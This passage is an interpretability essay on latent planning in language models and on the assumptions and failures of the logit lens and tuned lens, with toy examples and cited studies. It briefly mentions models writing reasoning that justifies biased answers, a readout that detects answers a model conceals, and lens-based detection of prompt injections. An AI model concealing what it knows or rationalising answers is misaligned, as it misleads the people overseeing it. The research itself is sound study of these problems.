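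Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested what one such representation does. They used the Jacobian lens, a readout based on how a hidden state tends to affect the model's present and future outputs. They showed a version of Claude a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The readout gave words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped the "repeat" and "switch" representations, the model's choice flipped in both cases.

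The prompt mentioned both strategies, so finding the words alone would have shown very little. The exchange is much better evidence because it shows that the represented strategy guides the choice. But it guides only a single choice between A and B, which leaves little room for adjusting means to an end, whereas writing a line of verse leaves more.

### The planned rhyme

To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could write the line and look for a rhyme only when it gets to the last word, or it could choose the last word first and write the rest of the line to fit it.

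Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how, they trained a replacement for the model's MLPs built from 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is inactive most of the time and often stands for a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the second line began.

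They then changed these features in the model itself. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" changed the final word, but only at the newline. Changing the features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led to wording that suited "habit" instead.

Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with the Jacobian lens. After "The soldier marched into the night," the readout at the start of the second line showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead. But they made the swap at every position, so this experiment, unlike the Haiku one, doesn't show that the model relied on the state at the start of the line.

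The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more for our question than the change of rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which sets two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to produce that word, and must also cause it to produce a context in which the word fits. Without the second condition, almost any prediction of a later word would count as planning. A model may represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", but it can write "is" next without knowing that the capital is Austin. They argue that most earlier studies looked for evidence of a goal and not for reasoning directed at one. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the model wouldn't need to plan.

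### Whose plan is it?

The hidden state at the newline contains something that stands for "rabbit", but computations at later positions produce "like", by reading the newline state through attention. The features are not specific to plans, and "rabbit" is part of a plan because of how the rest of the model uses it. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected is active over the word "green" in all sorts of text, and Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that their planning features seemed simply to represent the planned word.

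In this respect, replacing "fight" with "light" is like turning the thermostat's dial, because it changes the target and the model then reaches the new one in a different way. If the plan belongs to anything, it belongs to the model as it runs over several tokens.

In a further experiment, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. The words leading up to it were quite different from poem to poem. A poem about moonlight got "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and one about books got pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". We would expect this of a system that adjusts means to an end.

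But neither line rhymes with the one before it. The model wrote a sensible line leading to the word it had been given, and did not correct for the lost rhyme. So the evidence for a goal such as "finish on *rabbit*" is better than the evidence for a goal such as "make the lines rhyme". Another useful test would change the means instead of the goal, by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and checking whether the model still ends it on "rabbit".

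Planning of this sort may extend beyond a single line. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote out reasoning that justified those answers. If a model selects the answer first and writes the reasoning to fit, the planned endpoint again shapes the text before it, this time across a whole argument.

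It isn't clear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, which could mean the model often improvises or their method missed the features. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They found that the larger ones could rhyme more than half the time, and that models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

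Planning was easier to find over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got such cases right, and switching off its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". These features mostly worked through other features rather than by raising the score of "an" directly. When Hanna and Ameisen held the other features fixed, changing the planning features made much less difference.

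Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme from hidden states at the end of the first line in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and more easily in larger ones. But they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In the other models, the hidden state contained information about the rhyme that did not act as a goal for the model's writing.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found something different again in smaller models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He injected features for a new rhyme word at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, 703 began with the injected word, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. He also replaced the entire newline state, at every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing.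 Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the Haiku result, since his models were much smaller and he had to find the features by a different method. It does show that the same kind of content can act as a goal in one model and only prompt the next word in another.

### Networks with a target at every layer

Much of the case against goals in layers depended on standard training, which scores only the last layer's predictions. Some networks are also trained on predictions from earlier layers. In *LayerSkip* (2024), for example, Elhoushi and colleagues at Meta applied the model's output head to intermediate layers during training and penalised wrong predictions there too. They did this to make text generation faster, since the program running the model can then draft a few tokens from an early layer and use the remaining layers to check them.

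If $L_k$ is the loss on predictions made after layer $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that training gives it, the training signal for layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_\ell} = \sum_{k \ge \ell} w_k \, \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \theta_\ell}.$$

In standard training, every $w_k$ is zero except the last. In early-exit training, layer $\ell$ affects the loss at its own exit and at every later exit, and reducing one of these losses can increase another. In the toy model, a larger Rome component from layer 1 reduced the final loss, because layer 2 would turn it into "Paris". A loss directly after layer 1 would be lower with a smaller Rome component, since "Paris" is the correct answer there too. Training on both losses would have to result in a compromise or a different division of labour between the layers.

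We can now say that part of the layer's function is to produce a state that predicts the next token through the output head, because that effect helps explain the layer's weights. A "Rome" readout after that layer is no longer a side effect, and if "Paris" was correct, the layer has failed at something it was selected to do. When the program stops there and outputs the token, it is fair to say that "layer 8 predicted Rome".

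But a target in training does not have to become a goal, as a distantly related experiment makes clear. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gave individual units inside each layer a target of their own. He wanted each unit to act as a detector, with a value $v$ near 1 when its feature was present and near 0 when it was absent, so he penalised values in between. With mean $\mu$, the average penalty is

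$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v).$$

The penalty is zero for a unit that is 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the other half, but it is also zero for a unit that is always 0. The second kind is easier to learn, so when the penalty was too strong, training produced units that had the same value for every input and therefore detected nothing. Oskin fixed this by adding a second term that required the units' values to vary.

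An early-exit layer does better than this, because it can predict text well only by responding to it. But it still doesn't adjust means to an end, since after training it receives no loss and cannot retry a bad prediction. In *LayerSkip*, the later layers check the drafted tokens, and the program replaces the ones that fail. The early layers, the later layers and the program together make the kind of correction we would look for in a system with a goal.

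## What the logit lens assumes

The final hidden state is the state after any earlier layer plus all the updates that follow:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k .$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum and applies the output head to $h_\ell$ alone. It therefore gives exactly the probabilities the model would output if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing. We would get the same probabilities by deleting those layers and running the rest of the model.

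But people usually want to know about the intact model, where the later layers add a great deal to the state. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured the updates in eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The updates grew with depth, by up to ten times in the last stretch of layers, and were nearly at right angles to the existing state. An update in the same direction as the state would only lengthen it, which wouldn't change the order of the tokens. These updates mostly move the state in new directions, so they can reorder the tokens completely.

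If we treat a reading as a description of what $h_\ell$ contains, we assume that layer $\ell$ encodes content in the same coordinates as the last layer, that the later layers make no systematic contribution, and that the final normalisation suits an earlier state. We also assume that a single token can name the content and that the content concerns the next token at this position. Any of these assumptions can be false in a model that works well.

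### Shared coordinates

In the toy model from the first section, the state after layer 1 is (0.2, 0.5), and the lens ranks "Rome" first. Suppose that layer 1 instead stores this state rotated by 90 degrees, as (−0.5, 0.2), and that the next layer undoes the rotation before doing its usual computation. The final state is still (2.0, 0.0), so the model still outputs "Paris". But the logits after layer 1 are −0.5 for "Paris", 0.2 for "Rome" and 0.3 for "the", so the lens ranks "the" first. If we reversed the rotation before applying the lens, it would rank "Rome" first again.

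Trained transformers probably don't rotate their whole state like this, and *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons. The first is the residual connection, which leaves the coordinates unchanged unless a layer adds something. To rotate the state, a layer has to compute the difference between the rotated state and the original, then add it. In the toy model, turning (0.2, 0.5) into (−0.5, 0.2) takes an update of (−0.7, −0.3), which is 1.4 times as long as the state, and undoing the rotation takes another equally long update. The second reason is weight decay, the penalty on large weights, which discourages large changes that don't improve the output.

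This makes a wholesale rotation unlikely, but it doesn't determine which directions a layer uses for new content. A middle layer could write "spider" along a direction that has little to do with the row for "spider" in the unembedding matrix. As long as a later layer can read that direction and write "eight" where the output head can read it, the model has nothing to undo and is not penalized.

Belrose and colleagues use the term representational drift for when different layers encode the same content in different directions. As evidence, they compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B, which record how the dimensions vary together across many texts. After they removed two unusually large dimensions that dominated the comparison, the matrices were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were. They also found that the covariance often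 changes sharply at the final layer, the only one whose states the output head was trained on. This evidence is indirect, because the covariance would also change if the layers kept the same coordinates but stored different content in them.

The lens's failures are more direct evidence. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, an early family of open models. He tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the readout, so that this layer could make any final change of coordinates:

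$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell))\big).$$

This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues give an example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo in which the top tokens make no sense before layer 21. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the two models in which it often returned the input token.

Those models date from 2021 and 2022, but newer ones have the same problem. Lombardo and colleagues counted how often the lens's top token matched the model's final choice. They divided each model into three phases, on average about the first fifth of the layers, the middle three fifths and the last fifth. The lens matched the final choice about 1% of the time in the first phase, 3–10% in the second and 30–50% in the third. When they first passed the states through a learned translation, as the tuned lens does, the two already matched 28–33%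 of the time after layer 1.

A learned translation can get some of these hits just by favouring common tokens, so the higher figure doesn't show that layer 1 has computed a third of the answers. But guessing "the" every time, without using the hidden states, would probably do better than the logit lens does in the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that "the" makes up around 4–5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia.

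The lens can show almost nothing even when a layer's state contains plenty of relevant information. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) examined eight omnimodal models, which take in several kinds of input besides text. In five of them, the lens could pick out the correct answer in the middle layers, although it faded before the output. In the other three, the lens showed almost no signal at any layer, while linear probes still decoded the misleading signal being studied with 83–99% accuracy. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the probes were trained to detect a signal, while the lens had to rank a particular token without any training.

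Still, the coordinates overlap enough for the lens to be useful. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the plain logit lens strongly predicts where steering vectors work, despite the mismatch between layers. (Researchers add these vectors to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour.) This would be hard to explain if the middle layers' coordinates were unrelated to those of the output head.

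### What the later layers add on average

Even with shared coordinates, the lens sets all later updates to zero, which Belrose and colleagues call a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add much the same vector on every input, the model may rely on it as a constant. The output head is then trained only on states that include this constant, but the lens gives it states from earlier layers, which lack it.

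In the original toy example, without the rotation, the later layers add (1.8, −0.5) on this prompt. Suppose they add (1.0, −1.0) on average over many prompts. An obvious correction is to add this average to the state before reading it. This turns (0.2, 0.5) into (1.2, −0.5), and the top token changes from "Rome" to "Paris", which is what the model finally outputs. But the same correction also gives "Paris" for a state of (0, 0), which holds nothing, so the change doesn't show that layer 1 held the right answer.

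| State after layer 1 | Vector given to the output head | Paris | Rome | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.2, 0.5) | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Rotated | (−0.5, 0.2) | 19% | 38% | 42% |
| Original, plus the average update | (1.2, −0.5) | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| Zero, plus the average update | (1.0, −1.0) | 67% | 9% | 24% |

So the answer came from the correction, which raises Paris's logit by 2 relative to Rome's whatever the state is. The state itself favours Rome by only 0.3. The top token doesn't show that preference, but the gap between the logits does, since Rome trails Paris by 1.7 instead of the 2 it would trail by with a zero state.

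Including the average should give a better forecast of the model's output. But to support a claim about what this particular state contains, we should also apply the corrected readout to a zero or average state and look at the difference.

Belrose and colleagues measured the uncorrected lens's bias by averaging its predictions over many positions, averaging the model's actual predictions in the same way, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased readout would have a divergence of zero even if it was often wrong about individual tokens, because its errors would cancel out. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. Roughly, the lens gave the tokens that the model predicts between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the average probability that the model gave them. For comparison, the average predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter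 Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

They argue that this bias rules out reading the sequence of predictions as a belief that the model updates. A rational person who expects to be more confident of something tomorrow should be more confident of it today, so her changes of mind should not be predictable. The lens's readings do change predictably. If the lens always underrates commas at layer 20 and the final layer always corrects this, anyone could make money by betting on commas against the layer 20 reading. This counts against treating the readings as beliefs, but it doesn't show that the model is irrational, since the model never computes or acts on those readings.

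### Normalisation and very large values

For the normalisation step in the output head, many recent models, including the Llama family, use RMSNorm, which divides each of the $d$ numbers in the state by their root mean square and multiplies it by a learned factor $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h)_i = g_i \, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}} .$$

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) leaves this step out of its equations for the residual stream to keep the additive structure clear, and notes that other interpretability studies often do the same. The step matters for the logit lens because the model learns the factors $g_i$ only from final states, and because dividing by the root mean square discards the length of the state.

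If we add RMSNorm to the toy model, with every factor set to 1, the layer 1 state (0.2, 0.5) becomes about (0.53, 1.31). The lens then gives "Rome" 67%, up from 49% without normalisation. It would also give 67% for (0.02, 0.05), a state so small that the later layers' updates would far outweigh it. In the model's actual run, the head divides by the root mean square of the final state (2.0, 0.0), which is 1.41. The layer 1 state therefore contributes 0.35 to the final Rome logit, compared with 1.31 under the lens, and the later updates cancel that contribution.

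Normalisation can also change which tokens rank highest. *VISIT* (2023) applied the lens before and after the first normalisation step inside GPT-2's layers. Function words such as "the" and "not" lost the most probability, and content words such as "Microsoft" gained the most. This step is separate from the output head's normalisation but works the same way, with its own learned factors.

The scale causes more trouble when a few dimensions have values far larger than the rest, called massive activations. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) found between five and ten such dimensions in each of three Llama models and a Qwen3 model. The values peaked at 280 in the smallest model and between about 2,200 and 3,900 in the others. Later layers could in principle subtract these values but don't. The matrices that attention and the MLPs use to read the state mostly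 give these dimensions very little weight, while both continue to write to them.

The layers have therefore learned to work around the large values, but the output head may not have, because the values can change before they reach it. In LLaMA-13B, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a large negative value first appears in an early layer. Residual connections carry it forward until layer 39 counters it by adding a large positive value in the same dimension at the same token. The logit lens skips layer 39, so the middle-layer states it reads still contain the large negative value.

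For example, suppose the toy state has a third number, 10, which the last layer removes. The state is now (0.2, 0.5, 10), and RMSNorm shrinks the first two numbers to 0.03 and 0.09. If the output head ignores the third number, the lens gives "Paris" 34%, "Rome" 36% and "the" 29%, as if the model had almost no preference. If the output head's row for "the" instead has a small weight of 0.2 on the third number, "the" comes first. Training would have no reason to remove that weight, since the third number is always zero by the time the model uses its output head.

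These values also affect other readouts based on dot products. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout that detects answers a model knows but conceals. On Gemma-3, it detected 38.9% of these answers from the raw states and 73.5% once every dimension had been rescaled to have the same mean and spread.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to keep these values out of what the output head reads by training models of 160 and 290 million parameters, each with a protected channel used only for producing its answer. The large values came back inside that channel. As usual, they occurred at the first token of the text, so their effect on the lens is probably worst there and milder at most later positions.

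### There is always a top token

Softmax turns any set of scores into a probability distribution, so the lens cannot return "no answer yet". It gives a top token even for a state that contains nothing relevant.

Which token that is depends on the unembedding matrix. In the two-number toy model, the direction for "the" is (−1, −1), which is longer than the directions for "Paris" and "Rome" and points away from both. For a state with a random direction, the lens would rank "the" first about 40% of the time, and "Paris" and "Rome" about 30% each. "The" is therefore the most likely result for a state that the lens cannot decode, so getting it for the rotated state gave no reason to think that layer 1 was preparing to output an article.

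A flat distribution isn't a reliable sign that the answer is missing either. The toy state with the large third number gave nearly equal probabilities, even though its Rome component hadn't changed. With normalisation, the tiny state (0.02, 0.05) gave a fairly confident "Rome".

A partial safeguard is to apply the lens to vectors that cannot contain the answer and check whether the same tokens appear. *VISIT* used random vectors as this control. Hidden states from unrelated prompts would be a stricter control, because they share the dimensions with large values and other peculiarities of real hidden states.

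### Common and rare tokens

When a prompt gives a model little to go on, the model falls back on common tokens. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in the unembedding matrix encodes how common each token is. They found such a direction in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with between 0.4 and 405 billion parameters. To find it, they looked for the vector $d$ whose dot products with the token rows best matched the logarithms of the tokens' frequencies in a large collection of text. Any normalised state $y$ can then be split into a part along $d$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

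$$y = \lambda d + y_{\text{context}} .$$

If $f(w)$ is the frequency of token $w$ and $W_w$ its row in the unembedding matrix, the probability of $w$ is approximately proportional to

$$f(w)^{\lambda} \, \exp(W_w \cdot y_{\text{context}}) .$$

A $\lambda$ of 1 gives common tokens the full boost for their frequency, a $\lambda$ of 0 gives them none, and a negative $\lambda$ penalizes them. If "the" is a thousand times as common as "Louvre", moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of "the" against "Louvre" by a thousand, even if the rest of the state doesn't change.

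Liu and colleagues measured $\lambda$ on final states, where it varies with context as one would expect. It was lower after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after "In this world, we can find the". In Llama models, it fell over the course of a Wikipedia passage but stayed high when they shuffled the tokens. When they spliced two passages together, it jumped at the join and then fell again.

The same algebra applies to any vector passed to the output head, including an intermediate state. Suppose the later layers set the frequency component. An early state might then contain a fairly good guess from the context while the lens shows obscure words, because those layers have not yet boosted the common tokens. Or the state might have a large component along $d$ for an unrelated reason, and then commas and articles would fill the list.

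In some older models, the boost comes from the output head itself. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) studied BERT and GPT-2, whose normalisation adds a learned constant to every state, and found that this constant points along the frequency direction. In the smaller of the standard BERT models, the hidden states before the head were almost at right angles to that direction. Including the constant in the lens therefore adds a preference for common tokens at every layer, even where the state has none, while leaving it out removes a preference that the model's real predictions have. Llama's RMSNorm has no such constant, so the preference must come from the state.

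Gupta and colleagues show that the choice of readout can change which tokens the early layers seem to favour. They grouped the logit lens's top tokens by how common they are. In the early layers, most were outside the thousand most common tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B the lens gave common tokens far less probability on average than the final layer did. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens after the same model's first layer were among the ten most common, such as "the", compared with 33% of the model's final predictions.

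Gupta and colleagues think that the logit lens fails to decode the early states, and that rare tokens come first because there are tens of thousands of them. The same may be true of the strange early tokens in GPT-2, such as "Garland". If so, we shouldn't call them the model's first guesses.

### One token at one position

Even after correcting for the coordinates, the average update and the scale, the readout is still a list of tokens, and many things a state could contain have no token of their own. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If "photo" appears in a readout, it could stand for photoperiodism, photography or a photo. The vocabulary has no name for other content, such as how far into a sentence the model is or which of two brackets it has yet to close.

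Such content still affects the lens's scores. The vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so almost any change to a state will alter some of the scores. If a layer records an open bracket along some direction, every token whose row points partly in that direction gets a higher score. On the grid, this may look like noise or like a prediction of an unrelated word.

It is also hard to say when an answer appears if it has several tokens. Gupta and colleagues asked models factual questions and used the tuned lens to find the layer at which each token of a correct answer became the top prediction. For three-token answers, such as "New York City", this happened on average around layer 27 for the first token in Pythia-6.9B. It happened around layers 20 and 12 for the second and third tokens, where the model could already read the earlier tokens of the answer. If "New" becomes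 the top prediction only at layer 27, the model may have identified the city at that layer, or it may have represented the city much earlier and needed more layers to determine the first token.

The logit lens also treats everything in a state as a prediction of the next token at that position. But as the Eiffel Tower example suggested, a state can contain information that only later positions will use. Attention heads at those positions must be able to read this information, but having it in the output head's coordinates would make the current prediction worse, for example by giving "France" a high score at "Tower". Training may therefore push it into directions where the logit lens is least likely to find it.

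## Learned translators and the claim that layers refine a guess

An obvious remedy for the logit lens's problems is to correct each hidden state before applying the output head. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate correction for each layer and called the result the tuned lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation or rescale individual dimensions, and the vector $b_\ell$ can supply what the later layers add on average. Together they form an affine map, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator. Training starts with an $A_\ell$ that leaves the state unchanged and a $b_\ell$ of zero, so the tuned lens is initially identical to the logit lens.

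### How a translator learns

The translator's task is to reproduce the model's final probabilities from an earlier state. Training adjusts it to lower the KL divergence between the two distributions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ is the model's final distribution, $Q$ is the lens's reading and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is large when the lens gives very little probability to a token that the model considers likely.

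The translator is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the next token in the text. If the model wrongly puts the Colosseum in Paris, the translator has to learn "Paris" too, so storing facts that the model lacks would not improve the match.

The model's weights stay fixed while the translators are trained. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a machine with eight GPUs could train the translators for a whole model in under an hour. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B models. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest, with 20 billion parameters.

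In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. Perplexity measures how badly a forecast predicts real text, and a perplexity of 10 is as bad as choosing evenly among ten tokens. The tuned lens was also much less biased, and it gave sensible readings in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens mostly fails.

Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a version of the same model fine-tuned for conversation. On conversation data, they did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. Fine-tuning apparently left the coordinates of the hidden states mostly unchanged.

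### A forecast of the output

The tuned lens gives roughly the best prediction of the model's output that an affine map can make from a single hidden state. This prediction differs from a guess already encoded in that state, because the map can do some of the later layers' computation.

In one version of the toy model, the state after layer 1 is (0.2, 0.5), and the last layer removes the Rome component and adds twice its value to the Paris component. The final state is (1.2, 0). A translator can learn this rule exactly:

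$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Readout after layer 1 | Paris | Rome | "the" | KL divergence from the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 36% | 49% | 15% | 0.38 bits |
| Tuned lens | 72% | 22% | 7% | 0 bits |

The tuned lens predicts the final output perfectly here, but only the last layer turns the Rome component into "Paris". If the state after layer 1 had been (0, 0.6), the tuned lens would have given the same 72%, even though that state has no Paris component. On the spider prompt, a translator could likewise learn to turn "spider" into "eight", and the reading would not show the intermediate result.

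A translator handles one position at a time, so it can't bring in a word from earlier in the text as attention does. In the "plasma" example, the word may reach the last position only when a late attention head copies it there. Until then, a translator reading that position could only predict the word from whatever else the state contains.

A translator might also get good forecasts from features that merely correlate with the output and that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the direction in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens's reading. They erased a direction by replacing the state's value along it with its average over many texts, then measured how far the reading moved. They repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found, then erased the same directions in the model itself.

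At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The experiment found no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model.

This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses. But the toy translator would pass the same check, since erasing the Rome component changes its reading and the model's output by the same amount. So the check can't distinguish a direction that holds the answer from one that later layers turn into the answer.

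The readings can also vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave models images and asked questions about them, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. They then gave small probes only the tuned lens's scores for the top two tokens at each layer, in practice "yes" and "no". The probes could still recover much about the image, including details the question didn't ask about. A shift from "no" to "yes" between two layers may therefore partly reflect something else in the image.

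### Different translators, different readings

A full translator needs about $d^2$ parameters for hidden states of $d$ numbers, which becomes expensive in large models. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, restrict the matrix to the form

$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_\ell C_\ell .$$

Here $C_\ell$ compresses the state to $r$ numbers, $B_\ell$ expands them back to the original size, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With states of 4,096 numbers and $r = 64$, this needs about 3% as many parameters as a full matrix. They trained 482 of these lenses on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, covering the attention and MLP components as well as the residual stream. They also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, which shows only that the method can run at that size.

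On the smallest GPT-2, restricted and full translators with the same number of parameters made equally good forecasts, with average KL divergences of 0.539 and 0.543. But their top tokens matched only 79% of the time. At the first layer, a smaller translator with $r = 64$ matched the full one's top token just 57% of the time, though its forecasts were probably slightly worse.

If two equally good forecasts put different tokens first, we need a further reason to prefer one of them before we can call its top token the layer's guess.

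Tuned-lens readings can be useful without being guesses. Belrose and colleagues used them to detect prompt injections, which are instructions inserted into a prompt to make the model misbehave. Detectors fitted to the readings from normal prompts spotted manipulated prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. Pettyjohn and colleagues got similar results on the same five tasks in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But a method that used the middle layer's hidden states without any lens did just as well on those tasks, so detection doesn't depend on translating the states into tokens.

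Pettyjohn and colleagues also compared where toxic words appeared in the readings with where an intervention reduced toxicity. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the outputs of the MLPs showed the least toxicity but were the best place to intervene. Changing the inputs to the MLPs, which looked much more toxic, made the model's text worse. Across the six types of component, the rank correlation between visible toxicity and the effect of intervening was −0.43. With only six types, this could easily be chance, but the MLP results alone show that the best place to intervene need not be where toxicity is most visible.

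### Iterative inference

Belrose and colleagues call the readings from successive layers a prediction trajectory, and they view each layer as updating a latent prediction of the next token. This view, known as iterative inference, comes from research on residual networks, image classifiers whose blocks add updates to a running state much as a transformer's layers do. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) formalized the view in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*.

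Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss from applying the final classifier directly to a state $h$. If the updates are small, the final loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_{k-1})}{\partial h_{k-1}} .$$

The gradient in each term points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a negative product means the block's update lowers the loss. Training lowers the final loss, so it encourages negative products. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore compare each block to a step of gradient descent that changes the state instead of the weights.

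However, training only requires the sum to be negative, not every term. As the toy model showed, training can even reward a layer for moving the state away from the answer if later layers make up for it.

So whether each block lowers the loss has to be measured. In four residual networks trained to classify small photographs, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the products were negative for every block, and more negative for later blocks. When they placed the classifier after each block in the last stage, accuracy rose gradually from block to block.

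They concluded that only some blocks refine a guess. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state drastically, and removing them ruined the predictions. Most of the later blocks made small changes and could be removed with little harm. Jastrzębski and colleagues called the drastic changes representation learning and the small ones iterative refinement.

They also ran the last block of one network 20 extra times, scaling down its updates to keep the state from growing too large. Among images that the network had only just got right or wrong, accuracy rose from 43% to 53%. We would expect this if the block moves a state towards the right class, but not if it builds a new feature from a specific kind of input. But the evidence is weak, because there were only about 51 such images and the loss on the test images went up.

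### Would any deep network look like this?

A tuned lens usually predicts the output better at each successive layer. This fits iterative inference, but we would expect the same from any deep network whose layers do useful work. An image classifier might detect lines in its first layers, then curves, circles, eyes and finally faces. Eyes and faces reveal more about what a picture shows than lines do, so a readout trained on each layer would become more accurate with depth, even though the early layers would hold no guess about the picture for later layers to revise.

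To tell the two apart, we need experiments for which they predict different results.

| Experiment | If layers refine one guess | If layers build features |
|---|---|---|
| Train a separate readout for each layer | Forecasts improve with depth | Forecasts improve with depth |
| Use the same readout at every layer | It works throughout, with growing accuracy | It works only near the layer it was made for |
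| Remove a layer | The prediction gets slightly worse | Later layers may lose an input they need |
| Replace the supposed guess | Later layers keep it or correct it | Later layers may ignore it |

Belrose and colleagues ran something close to the second experiment, applying each translator for Pythia 12B to the other layers. The forecasts got only modestly worse at neighbouring layers and tended to worsen with distance. The coordinates change slowly enough for one readout to work over a range of layers, though no single readout fits every layer perfectly.

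This is weaker support for refinement than it seems. The state after layer 20 is the state after layer 19 plus one update, so a readout made for layer 19 should still work reasonably well after layer 20, even if that layer added an unrelated feature. A useful comparison would be how well readouts for something other than the output, such as a word's part of speech, transfer between the same layers. If they transfer just as well, the result reflects residual connections and isn't evidence that layers refine a guess.

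*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) applied the unchanged output head at every layer of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, as the model read 330 English idioms with the last word missing. The median loss on the correct word fell almost steadily through the layers, as iterative inference predicts.

But the loss on the correct word also fell for idioms that the model got wrong, so a falling loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model is approaching its own answer. The layers might be raising the scores of all words that could plausibly end the phrase. Brothers and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and GPT-2 is one of the models on which the logit lens works best.

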